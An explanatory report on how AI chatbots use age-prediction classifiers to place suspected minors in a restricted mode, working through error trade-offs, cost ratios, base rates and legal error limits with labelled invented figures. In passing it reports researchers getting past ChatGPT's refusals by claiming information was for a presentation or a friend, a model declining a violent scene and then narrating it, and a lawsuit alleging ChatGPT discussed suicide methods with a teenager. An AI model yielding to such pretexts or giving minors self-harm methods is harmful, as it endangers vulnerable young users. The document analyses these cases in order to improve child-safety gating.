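# Setting the cut-off when a classifier's guess about a user decides what an AI model will do for them

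## How a guess about age comes to control what a model will do

Age prediction means using a person's behavior, conversation or account data to guess whether they are under 18, without asking for proof. Some companies that run AI chatbots now give the ordinary model to users their software guesses are adults, and a restricted mode to users it guesses are minors. In the restricted mode, the same model declines some requests and treats others with more caution. A gate consists of the classifier that makes the guess, the rule for acting on it, and the checks and appeals that can overturn it.

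A gate can fail by treating a minor as an adult (a missed minor) or by treating an adult as a minor (a wrongly restricted adult). Companies accept both errors because the alternatives also have faults. Asking for a birth date at sign-up stops only people who answer honestly, and demanding identity papers from everybody burdens every adult. Companies also face legal pressure. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faces lawsuits alleging that conversations with the chatbot contributed to the harm or deaths of young people, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). The company began rolling out age prediction in January 2026 and launched an expanded restricted mode, ChatGPT for Teens, in August.

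### ChatGPT's gate, from evidence to decision

In *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026) reviewed 85 publications on checking children's ages and found that researchers use "age verification" to mean inspecting a passport, estimating age from a face, accepting a typed birth date, and sometimes just blocking a page. They propose describing any such process by four links: the evidence that the user supplies or the service observes, the evaluation of that evidence by a person or a technical system, the claim about age that the evaluation establishes ("under 18", say, or "about 25"), and the decision that somebody makes because of the claim. Of the 251 processes they found in the literature, 63% were described with all four links. The link most often missing was the decision, even though the harm of a wrong guess depends almost entirely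 on it.

OpenAI estimates a ChatGPT user's age mostly from ordinary use. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the age of the account, the times of day when someone is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person talks about. None of these signals proves much alone. An account that asks about quadratic equations at four o'clock on weekdays might belong to a pupil, a tutor or a parent relearning algebra. A stated adult birth date doesn't settle the matter either, because OpenAI applies the protections to suspected minors whatever date their profile gives.

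A model then combines the signals. Classifiers of this sort usually produce a score that rises as the evidence points more strongly to a minor, and the company picks a cut-off. The system flags any account that scores at or above the cut-off as probably belonging to a minor. OpenAI describes its classifier's output only in words, as an estimate that an account "may belong to someone under 18".

OpenAI set its policy for doubtful cases before it had an age-prediction system. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), it undertook to "default to the under-18 experience" whenever it lacked confidence or complete information, and to give adults ways to prove their age. It repeated the commitment in slightly softer words at the January rollout. The policy favors a low cut-off on the score, but OpenAI did not specify in either announcement how low, or put a number on "not confident". It also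 cannot be applying the policy strictly, because it has the least information about new accounts, yet its help page describes some accounts that start in the adult version and move to the teen one when a later prediction changes.

The resulting claim is only a category, under 18 or not, which users can look up in their settings. It can come from the age on the account, the prediction, or a proof-of-age check. Ma and colleagues point out that a claim of this form doesn't show its source, so "over eighteen" looks the same whether it is based on a passport or a ticked box. The source matters when someone has to judge how far to trust the category, because a false birth date and a borderline score lead to quite different kinds of error.

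The decision is to switch on ChatGPT for Teens. The model then reduces graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and content that promotes extreme dieting or beauty standards. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* says the setting behind much of this is on by default and teenagers cannot turn it off, though a parent with a linked account may be able to. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also sets out rules for how the model talks to minors. The model must avoid romantic talk, must not foster emotional reliance on itself, and must not suggest that it is conscious or can feel. If a user tries to shortcut homework, the model may steer them toward a step-by-step study mode. Users see a reminder to take a break after 90 minutes of activity within a three-hour window, and OpenAI shows them no ads.

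A user in restricted mode can still do much of what the model allows other users to do. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes it as "the same capable ChatGPT" with extra tools and protections. An adult who mostly wants help with spreadsheets may lose little, but a novelist writing a violent scene loses more.

### Getting out of restricted mode, and into it

When a new prediction moves an adult into the teen version, their account keeps working and they receive an email and a prompt to verify their age. Persona, an outside identity company, runs the check and asks for a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or its own age prediction, so the "proof" can itself be an estimate made from a face. Once a user has verified, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. In January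 OpenAI promised that wrongly placed users would "always" have a fast way to correct the mistake with a selfie, but its help page now says that adults moved by an updated prediction can verify at any time, while availability for everyone else varies by account.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults who were stuck in teen mode after the rollout. Some of them objected that the process for getting out of it invaded their privacy.

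Restrictions can also be lifted. When OpenAI's system determines that a teenager has turned 18, the user gets about a week's notice before the protections are turned off and any link to a parent's account ends. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says that a minor wrongly classified as an adult can verify their age to keep the protections, but a parent cannot do it for them. This is a weak safeguard because it relies on a 16-year-old noticing that the restrictions are about to end and volunteering a document to keep them. A minor whom the classifier never flagged doesn't receive the notice. Since missed minors have almost no reason to complain and wrongly restricted adults have every reason to, the complaints a company receives will heavily underrepresent the minors it missed.

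### The errors on an invented service

Words like "accurate" are little help in comparing these errors, and the standard measures are easiest to learn with actual counts. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 100,000 held by minors and 900,000 by adults. The base rate, which is the share of minors among the users being tested, is then 10%. A real company would have to estimate this figure.

Suppose its classifier flags 88% of the minors and leaves 90% of the adults alone. The 88% is consistent with the miss rate of roughly 12% that press reports attributed to OpenAI's system, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The 90% is made up. The classifier would then sort the accounts as follows.

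| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 88,000 | 12,000 (missed minors) | 100,000 |
| Adults | 90,000 (wrongly restricted adults) | 810,000 | 900,000 |
| All accounts | 178,000 | 822,000 | 1,000,000 |

Two of the measures are each calculated from a single row. Sensitivity is the share of minors whom the classifier flags, 88,000 out of 100,000, or 88%. Specificity is the share of adults whom it does not flag, 810,000 out of 900,000, or 90%. Because each measure covers only one group, neither changes just because the service gains or loses teenagers, provided the new teenagers and adults behave like the old ones.

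The first column shows how far to believe a flag. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged accounts that belong to minors, which here is 88,000 out of 178,000, or about 49%. A flag from this classifier is therefore wrong slightly more often than it is right. This tends to surprise people who have just heard the figures 88% and 90%. It happens because adults outnumber minors nine to one, so the 10% of adults wrongly flagged are more people than the 88% of minors correctly flagged.

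The share of flags that are correct therefore depends heavily on the base rate. If minors held 2% of the accounts, the same classifier would flag 17,600 minors and 98,000 adults, and only about 15% of its flags would be right.

The likelihood ratio separates the strength of the evidence from the base rate. It is the number of times more probable a piece of evidence is from a minor than from an adult. Minors draw a flag 88% of the time and adults 10% of the time, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.88 / 0.10 = 8.8. To use it, state the base rate as odds and multiply:

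odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio = (1 / 9) × 8.8 ≈ 0.98

Odds of 0.98 to 1 are a probability of 0.98 / 1.98, or 49%, which matches the table. The absence of a flag is also evidence, with a ratio of 0.12 / 0.90, or about 0.13. It lowers the chance that an account belongs to a minor from 10% to roughly 1.5%. Applied to the 822,000 unflagged accounts, that gives the same 12,000 missed minors as before.

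Overall accuracy, the share of all accounts that the classifier gets right, is a misleading measure. It is 89.8% on the invented service, but a classifier that never flagged anybody would score 90% and miss every minor on the platform.

### Why one error falls only as the other rises

These counts all depend on the cut-off, which the company can change without changing the classifier. No cut-off can separate minors from adults perfectly, because their scores overlap. Some adults are students who keep school hours and talk about exams, and some 17-year-olds use a chatbot much as their parents do. Lowering the cut-off restricts more of the hard-to-spot minors, but also more of the adults who have the same scores. Raising it lifts restrictions on people in both groups. The figures below, also invented, show the effect for the same classifier and the same million accounts.

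| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed minors | Wrongly restricted adults | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 95% | 80% | 5,000 | 180,000 | 35% |
| As above | 88% | 90% | 12,000 | 90,000 | 49% |
| Higher | 72% | 97% | 28,000 | 27,000 | 73% |

As the cut-off comes down, more adults are restricted for each additional minor caught. Going from the highest to the middle setting catches 16,000 more minors and restricts 63,000 more adults, or about four adults for each minor. The next step down catches only 7,000 more minors and restricts 90,000 more adults, or about thirteen for each minor. The arithmetic alone does not determine which setting is correct. To reduce both errors at once, the company needs better evidence or a better classifier, because moving the cut-off reduces one error only by increasing the other.

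The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found the same trade-off when it tested six programs that estimate age from a photograph (NIST, 2024). It looked at a "challenge age" rule, under which a seller with a legal limit of 18 asks for further proof from anyone who looks younger than, say, 25. For a program from the British company Yoti, raising the challenge age from 22 to 31 cut the share of minors who passed unchallenged from 6.9% to 0.3%, in an average that gave most weight to older teenagers. It also raised the share of adults challenged from 4.7% to 19.9%. A chatbot's classifier involves the same trade-off, but these percentages are a poor guide to its performance in 2026 because the programs are several years old and estimate age from faces.

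NIST's error labels are the reverse of those in this report. Here, a positive result means the classifier has flagged someone, just as a positive medical test means a disease has been found, so a false positive is an adult who is flagged. In NIST's figures, a positive result means looking old enough to pass, so a "false positive" is a minor who gets through and a "false negative" is an adult who has to show proof. NIST still uses these labels in a results page for the Irish developer Daon that it updated in April 2026. A false positive rate of 3% in a NIST table therefore corresponds to a sensitivity of 97% in this report. On the invented service, that would mean 3,000 missed minors, but a reader who assumed the medical usage would expect 27,000 wrongly restricted adults.

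## Putting a price on each kind of error

On the invented service, lowering the cut-off by one step restricted about four adults for each extra minor caught, and lowering it by another step restricted about thirteen. Whether either step is worth taking depends on how bad the two errors are. The cost ratio expresses that judgment as the number of wrongly restricted adults a company counts as equal to one missed minor. A company with a ratio of 10 would take the first step but not the second.

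The price of an error is the gap between what happens to a person in the wrong mode and what would have happened to them in the right one:

cost ratio = (harm to a minor in the ordinary mode − harm to the same minor in restricted mode) / (loss to an adult from being in restricted mode)

When measuring the harm from a classifier's mistake, it is easy to forget to subtract the harm that would have happened anyway. If the classifier takes a 15-year-old for an adult and the ordinary model gives them dangerous advice about self-harm, the product has failed badly, but the mistake added no harm if the restricted model would have given the same advice.

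### What a missed minor may meet

The two modes could differ most on sexual role-play. On ChatGPT they differ less than one might expect, because OpenAI has not released the erotic mode it planned for adults. Companion apps, which people use as simulated friends or partners, carry a larger risk. *AI Companions Decoded* describes how Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, and clinicians from Stanford tested Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and similar products. The apps easily produced sexual material and dangerous advice. According to Fortune (2025), a Florida mother has sued Character.AI over the suicide of her teenage son, who she said had an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship with a chatbot.

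Harmful conversations about suicide are presumably rarer, and the worst outcome is death. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Refusals alone are weak protection. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* describes researchers who got past them by claiming the information was for a presentation or a friend. If the same excuse also works in restricted mode, putting a teenager in that mode prevents little.

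The same problem occurs with violent role-play on accounts that OpenAI already treats as belonging to minors. OpenAI's rules for the model forbid first-person violent role-play with minors, even when it is not graphic. Testers for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) asked for a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun. The model declined, then began narrating the scene in the next sentence.

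A missed minor also goes without the alerts that OpenAI can send to a linked parent when a conversation suggests serious danger. That loss may be smaller than it sounds. The testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parents and disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations of up to an hour, but triggered no alerts. OpenAI replied that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours, though some test accounts had been linked for longer. Separate testing over several weeks produced four alerts.

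### How much restricted mode changes the outcome

Common Sense Media ran the same prompts before and after ChatGPT for Teens launched in August 2026. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists first judged that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers then put the prompts to ChatGPT on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent, once between mid-July and mid-August and again between late August and late September.

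| Share of responses to the 201 prompts that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

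The share of responses with a hotline referral did fall, from 63% to 3% on depression prompts and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm prompts, but it rose from 4% to 58% on substance use prompts. The share offering some resource hardly changed, and more responses directed the teenager to an adult, which may help a 13-year-old more than a phone number. Clinical reviewers thought much of the advice was sound, but they found that the model had almost stopped asking follow-up questions, such as whether the user was safe at that moment. The nonprofit rated the product an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18.

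The launch made no difference to sexual role-play, because ChatGPT refused the explicit requests both before and after it. A company that used the list of new protections to estimate the harm of missing a minor would get this item wrong, since it would credit the new version with a refusal that teenagers were already getting.

Even so, these figures can't go straight into the cost ratio. The testers warn that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods. More importantly, both sets of accounts belonged to declared teenagers, so the test compares an older teen version with a newer one, while the ratio needs the difference between the teen and adult versions. Researchers could measure that difference by sending the same prompts in the same week to a teen account and to an account that has passed a proof-of-age check, then having clinicians grade the answers without knowing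 which account each came from. The nonprofit ran some accounts registered to 19-year-olds, but only to see whether the classifier would detect that the user sounded 13.

A restricted mode could even make some outcomes worse. If the teen settings did cause the drop in hotline referrals, flagging a user with depression would make a referral less likely, whether the user is a correctly flagged minor or an adult flagged by mistake.

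### What a wrongly restricted adult loses

How much a misclassified adult loses also depends on the restrictions. Under a settlement between Meta and 52 attorneys general of US states and territories, teenagers on Instagram and Facebook will be able to use only messaging from midnight to 6 a.m. and will be limited to two hours a day, unless a supervising parent relaxes the limits. A night-shift nurse whom Meta mistook for a 17-year-old would lose most of the service during the hours she uses it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, adds that Meta has used some of the content standards it will apply to teen accounts to remove information about abortion medication, and has applied them inconsistently to posts about breast cancer and self-examination (EFF, 2026).

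An adult misclassified as a minor gives up some privacy by proving their age, and a leaked passport scan can't be taken back. Promises to delete the evidence help, but EFF found gaps in Meta's. The settlement requires age-check data to be deleted within a "reasonable" time but doesn't define the term, and it allows Meta to keep some records of the check for longer to catch people who evade it.

The indignity to an adult who is mistaken for a child and asked for ID is harder to quantify. Some people will laugh, some will be insulted, and a few will leave. The ratio should include what those adults lose by leaving but not the company's lost subscription, because counting that would present a commercial interest as a judgment about harm.

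The ratio doesn't include one large loss of privacy. Age prediction examines everyone's behavior, including that of adults it classifies correctly, wherever the company sets the cut-off. This loss is relevant to whether the company should have a gate at all, but it doesn't help in choosing the cut-off.

### A worked ratio

In this example, which uses invented figures, one point is the burden of a single proof-of-age check, and both kinds of error are scored over a year. Of 100 wrongly restricted adults, 50 never notice, 40 take the check (1 point each), 8 stay restricted and go without things they want (5 points each), and 2 leave (10 points each). The total is 100 points, or an average of 1 per adult. The score for a missed minor is the reduction in risk that restricted mode would have brought, multiplied by the severity of the harm.

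| Harm | Yearly chance, ordinary mode | Yearly chance, restricted mode | Severity (points) | Cost of a miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual role-play | 4% | 1% | 100 | 3 |
| Harmful advice on self-harm | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2,000 | 4 |
| Violent role-play | 10% | 8% | 50 | 1 |
| Total | | | | 8 |

The ratio is 8 to 1, but it is sensitive to the assumptions about self-harm. If restricted mode gave no better advice on self-harm, the ratio would fall to 4 to 1. If someone rated that harm at 20,000 points, which is not unreasonable when the outcome can be death, it would rise to 44 to 1. At that rating, the ratio depends almost entirely on a small reduction in a rare event. I know of no company that has published a measurement of that reduction, so a range is a more honest result than a single number.

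### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

Adding a feature for adults makes it more harmful to mistake a minor for an adult, even when the classifier stays the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The company first planned to launch it in December, then in the first quarter of 2026. In January it briefed its council of eight advisers on wellbeing and AI, who unanimously opposed the plan. One warned that OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach". The advisers argued that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way to access it.

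The age classifier, which reportedly classified roughly 12% of minors as adults "at times", was one of the obstacles. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, put the number of users under 18 at about 100 million a week. If the 12% rate held for all of them, ChatGPT would treat 12 million minors a week as adults. The Next Web, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that the classifier was wrong about roughly 10% of users. That rate also counts adults who were wrongly restricted, and they could make up most of the errors.

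Twelve million misses matter much less while the adult version also refuses erotica. In the worked example, suppose an erotic mode raised a missed minor's yearly chance of sexual role-play from 4% to 20%. The role-play line would rise from 3 points to 19, and the cost ratio from 8 to 24. The miss rate would probably rise too, so a rate measured before the mode launched would be too low. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online* (2026) points out that minors have less reason to evade a gate when its restrictions barely worsen the service for them.

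OpenAI postponed the launch in early March and shelved the mode indefinitely later that month, saying it first wanted to study the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment. Age errors were only part of the reason. Engineers also had trouble keeping illegal scenarios out of the model's output, staff objected, and some investors saw little profit in the mode. In September 2026 the mode still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

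### Getting a ratio out of people

Few people can say offhand how many times worse one error is than the other, but they can compare cases. The direct method is to ask how many adults they would restrict to protect one more minor. The question should specify whether the minor is 14 or 17, which features are restricted, how long the restriction lasts, and what the adult must do to lift it. The interviewer can start with one adult, then try 5, 20 and 100, and note where the answer changes. The interviewer should then work down from 1,000, because people tend to stay near the first number they hear. Parents, teenagers, clinicians and adults who have been through a check should answer separately, since an average would hide their disagreement.

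Some people will say that no number of restricted adults is too many if it catches one more minor. In the invented service, going from the lowest cut-off to restricting everybody would catch the last 5,000 minors and restrict 720,000 more adults, or 144 for each minor. Some of them will accept that, particularly if adults can lift the restriction with a selfie, and others will decide that 144 is too many.

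The second method uses a company's existing cut-off to infer how many restricted adults it considers as bad as one missed minor. On the invented service, a company that chose the middle setting over the higher and lower ones thinks a missed minor is at least as bad as about four restricted adults, but no worse than about thirteen. If the scores are calibrated, the cut-off gives the ratio directly. An account scored 0.1 is nine times as likely to belong to an adult as to a minor, so a company that flags accounts scored 0.1 or higher is treating one missed minor as equal to nine restricted adults.

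Working backward requires both error rates and the base rate. In the NIST example, raising the challenge age reduced the share of minors missed by 6.6 percentage points and increased the share of adults challenged by 15.2 points. About 21 more adults would be challenged for each additional minor caught if there were nine adults for every minor, or about 2.3 if there were equal numbers of each. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation for ChatGPT, because the press reports gave no separate error rate for adults.

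An implied ratio may also be accidental, because the team might have chosen the cut-off to keep complaints down or copied it from another product. The two methods are most useful together. If managers state a ratio of 50 and their cut-off implies 5, they should change the stated ratio or the cut-off, or explain the difference.

### Why people disagree about the ratio

Child-safety groups favor a high ratio largely because the worst harms to minors are permanent, while an adult can usually undo a restriction in minutes. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to keep known teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work, and to treat everyone not verified as an adult as underage. On the invented service, that is close to restricting 144 adults to protect one minor.

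Civil-liberties groups answer that losing anonymity can be permanent too. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Fortune (2026), welcomed the Meta settlement's tools for families but objected to "invasive age assurance" for all users. Regulators use "age assurance" to cover both age prediction and proof-of-age checks. NetChoice, an industry group with interests of its own, makes a similar complaint about New York's rules and fairly notes that the firms praising them sell age checks.

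Their other argument is about teenagers themselves. Ruane objected that the settlement limits all children's access regardless of their individual needs, and EFF fears that state officials will press Meta to hide posts about sexuality and reproductive health. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related point when he vetoed a chatbot bill, AB 1064, in 2025. He called the interactions it targeted abhorrent but wrote that the state could not prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping them from using it.

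This argument changes the top of the fraction. If restricted mode keeps a 16-year-old from sexual-health information she needs, that loss offsets some of the protection, so mistaking her for an adult does less net harm than the list of harms suggests. The two camps disagree partly about values and partly about facts that a company could measure, such as how often restricted mode refuses a harmless health question. Until someone measures this, a very high ratio is easier to defend for erotica, where a teenager loses little if refused, than for health topics. A company can use a different ratio for each.

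### What the law requires

A few legal instruments now set a permitted error rate, and the clearest examples are American ones that concern social media. A federal judge entered the Meta settlement as a judgment on August 26, 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*. Within a year, age checks that Meta licenses from other firms must classify no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 as adults, and no more than 10% of those aged 16 and 17. For Meta's own methods, the limits are 7% and 14% in the first year and 5% and 10% in the second. The judgment calls these errors false positives, as NIST does.

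New York's rules under its SAFE for Kids Act cover social media feeds and take effect on January 25, 2027. They limit the share of minors that an age check may miss, from 0.1% for the youngest children to 15% for 17-year-olds, according to Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect*. ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) adds that an accredited outside body must test and certify each method every year. New York may have set looser limits near 18 because it believes missing a 17-year-old does less harm, or because 17-year-olds are hard to tell from 18-year-olds.

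Meta's settlement sets no limit on how often adults are wrongly restricted and gives those adults only a right to appeal. New York requires companies to test for that error and to offer a route that doesn't need government identification, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026). Makers of home pregnancy tests also fix one error rate and accept whatever the other turns out to be, according to the blog Educated Guesswork. A company could meet a limit on missed minors by restricting nearly everyone, so the limit can rule out cut-offs that are too high but doesn't determine which of the others is best.

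American chatbot rules are less numerical. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, sets disclosure, safety and reporting duties for companion chatbots, according to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* (2026). Another California law, AB 1043, will require devices to pass an age bracket to apps from January 2027. The Record's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws* notes that the law relies on an age entered when a parent sets up the device and doesn't require photo identification. The U.S. Congress' *GUARD Act* (2025), still a bill, would bring age verification to chatbots.

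In the UK, Ofcom's *Part 3 guidance on highly effective age assurance* sets four criteria: technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. It sets no universal threshold for them, as the identity-checking firm Regula observes, and it considers a user's own statement of age too weak. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms open to minors to take proportionate steps to protect them, and Australia has required large social media platforms since December 2025 to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Neither law sets a permitted error rate. EU data-protection law also pushes companies to collect less data, according to PPC Land's *Age assurance* (2026).

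## Estimating how many users are minors

A company that has settled its cost ratio still needs to know its base rate, the share of its users who are minors, before it can choose a cut-off. A company with a cost ratio of 10 will accept restricting up to 10 more adults to catch one more minor. On the invented service, where minors hold 10% of the accounts, that company would move from the highest cut-off to the middle one. If minors held 2%, the same move would catch 3,200 more minors and restrict 68,600 more adults, or about 21 for each minor, so the company should keep the highest cut-off.

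### Why a company can't simply count them

Birth dates on file are an unreliable way to count minors, because minors who want the adult version have a reason to lie. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17 by Common Sense Media. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, yet 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. This is good evidence that age limits fail, but a poor guide to how many accounts have a false birth date, because some of these children will have borrowed a parent's account or found a service with no age check. Companies do not seem to have published the number of accounts with false birth dates.

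Surveys avoid the problem of false birth dates, but they count people, while a gate acts on accounts. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 100 of them, or 10%, are minors. If 300 of the adults keep a second account for work, minors hold 100 of 1,300 accounts, or 7.7%. If, in addition, 30 of the minors use a parent's account instead of their own, minors hold 70 of 1,270 accounts, or 5.5%.

Those 30 shared accounts have no correct label. A parent may use one for work and a child may use the same one for homework. Flagging the account restricts the parent, and not flagging it gives the child the ordinary model. Before estimating the base rate, the company has to decide whether to count accounts that a minor owns, accounts that a minor ever uses, or individual conversations with minors, because each gives a different rate.

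### What surveys and user counts support

Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025 and found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily. A year later, the Youth AI Safety Institute reported that 77% of teenagers had ever used AI in their free time, but only 47% of teenagers and 26% of 9- to 12-year-olds used it at least weekly. Some of the difference between 64% and 77% is probably growth, but the questions also differed. A company that counts weekly users should start from the weekly figures.

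A survey of minors alone can't give a base rate, which also depends on how many adults use the service. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) puts use at 80% among children and two-thirds among adults. These rates have to be weighted by population. The UK has roughly thirteen adults for every person aged 13 to 17, so for each teenager in that group there are 0.8 teenage users and 13 × 0.67, or about 8.7, adult users. Minors would therefore be about 8% of users. If children from the age of 8 are included, there are only about seven adults for each child, and the share rises to 15%. Both results assume that the 80% applies equally at every age, which probably overstates use among the youngest.

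Companies' own counts lead to similar numbers. OpenAI announced early in 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to Search Engine Land. The press reported 100 million minors a week, which would make the base rate about 11%. The total passed 1 billion active users by the end of July, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and an OpenAI executive later put it at 1.2 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). With 1.2 billion users, the base rate would be about 8% if the number of minors had stayed at 100 million, but still 11% if it had grown in proportion to the total, to 133 million.

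OpenAI tends to publish percentages of its teenage users without saying how many it has. In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), for instance, it reported that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. OpenAI can presumably calculate this only for the teenagers it has identified, so the figure leaves out the minors it missed.

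For a general-purpose chatbot, a base rate of minors between 8% and 15% is defensible. The rate could be far higher for a companion app popular in schools and far lower for a tool sold to accountants.

### Correcting the classifier's own count

A company with a classifier can also estimate how many users are minors by counting flagged accounts. If OpenAI reached its 100 million this way, the figure needs correcting, because the share of accounts flagged is not the share that belong to minors. On the invented service, the classifier flags 17.8% of accounts when minors hold 10%. Rogan and Gladen worked out the correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978).

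Flags come from minors caught correctly and from adults caught by mistake:

share flagged = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms that contain the base rate gives:

share flagged = base rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the base rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

base rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

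The numerator subtracts the flags that would appear if every user were an adult. On the invented service that is 10% of accounts, which leaves 7.8 percentage points. The denominator is the rate at which the classifier flags minors (88%) minus the rate at which it flags adults (10%), or 78 points. Dividing 0.078 by 0.78 gives 0.10, the true base rate. If the classifier flagged minors and adults equally often, the denominator would be zero and the flags would give no information about the base rate.

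The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. The next table keeps the share flagged at 17.8% and varies the error rates the company assumes for its classifier.

| Sensitivity the company assumes | Specificity the company assumes | Estimated base rate | Estimated minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 90% (both correct) | 10.0% | 100,000 |
| 88% | 88% | 7.6% | 76,300 |
| 88% | 92% | 12.3% | 122,500 |
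| 86% | 90% | 10.3% | 102,600 |
| 90% | 90% | 9.8% | 97,500 |

An error of two percentage points in the assumed specificity changes the estimate by more than 20,000 minors, while the same error in sensitivity changes it by less than 3,000. The specificity error has a larger effect because it applies to the adults, and two percent of the adults is 18,000 people, while two percent of the minors is only 2,000.

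The problem gets worse as the share of minors falls. If minors held 2% of the accounts, the classifier would flag 11.6% of all users. A company that believed its specificity was 88% would then calculate a base rate of −0.6%, and one that believed it was 92% would get 4.5%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that a negative result means no possible base rate could have produced that share of flags with those error rates. Either the error rates were measured badly or they don't hold for the population tested.

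Edwards and colleagues also work through a real case that shows the risk of relying on a small validation study. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test in East Africa, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. In an earlier study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given correct negative results for 31 of 32 uninfected women. Correcting for these error rates lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. About four-fifths of the variance came from the specificity, which was estimated from those 32 women.

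Suppose the invented service measured its error rates on 1,000 known minors and 1,000 known adults. The same formula gives a standard error of about 1.1 points for the base rate, so the true figure could easily be 8% or 12%. Having a million accounts hardly helps, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from testing only 1,000 adults. Testing 10,000 adults would cut the standard error to about 0.4 points. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* warns that the confidence interval Rogan and Gladen proposed performs poorly, because it assumes a bell-shaped error. Edwards and colleagues mention the alternative of resampling both sets of data many times and looking at the spread of the estimates.

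### Which users reach the gate

The relevant base rate is the share of minors among the users the classifier is applied to. A service that asks for a birth date can put everyone who reports being under 18 straight into restricted mode, as OpenAI does. The classifier is then used only to find minors among users who said they were adults, a group that contains fewer minors than the whole user base.

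The hypothetical service has not asked users for their birth dates. Suppose it starts asking, adults answer truthfully, and the classifier still catches 88% of the minors who lie.

| Minors who give their true age | Minors left among declared adults | Base rate among declared adults | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 10.0% | 49% |
| 30% | 70,000 | 7.2% | 41% |
| 60% | 40,000 | 4.3% | 28% |
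| 90% | 10,000 | 1.1% | 9% |

When more minors give their real age, fewer are missed overall, but a smaller share of the classifier's flags are correct because it still flags 90,000 adults in every row. The assumption about the 88% is also optimistic. If the classifier treats a stated adult age as evidence of adulthood, it will probably do worse on the minors who lied.

The share of users who are minors can also differ between features. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 57% of American teenagers had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for help with schoolwork, 47% for fun, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Since 64% of teenagers had used chatbots at all, about 84% of teenage users had used them for schoolwork and 19% for emotional support or advice. At those rates, 84,000 minors on the invented service would use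 a homework tool. If 5% of adults also used it, minors would be 65% of its users. If 19% of adults sought emotional support, minors would be 10% of the people doing so, the same share as on the whole service.

Press summaries can hide differences between uses. Chatterjee (2026), in *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*, reported that four in five teenagers use chatbots for those two purposes. That may be true of the two combined, but the 80% figure should not be used to calculate a cut-off for emotional conversations alone.

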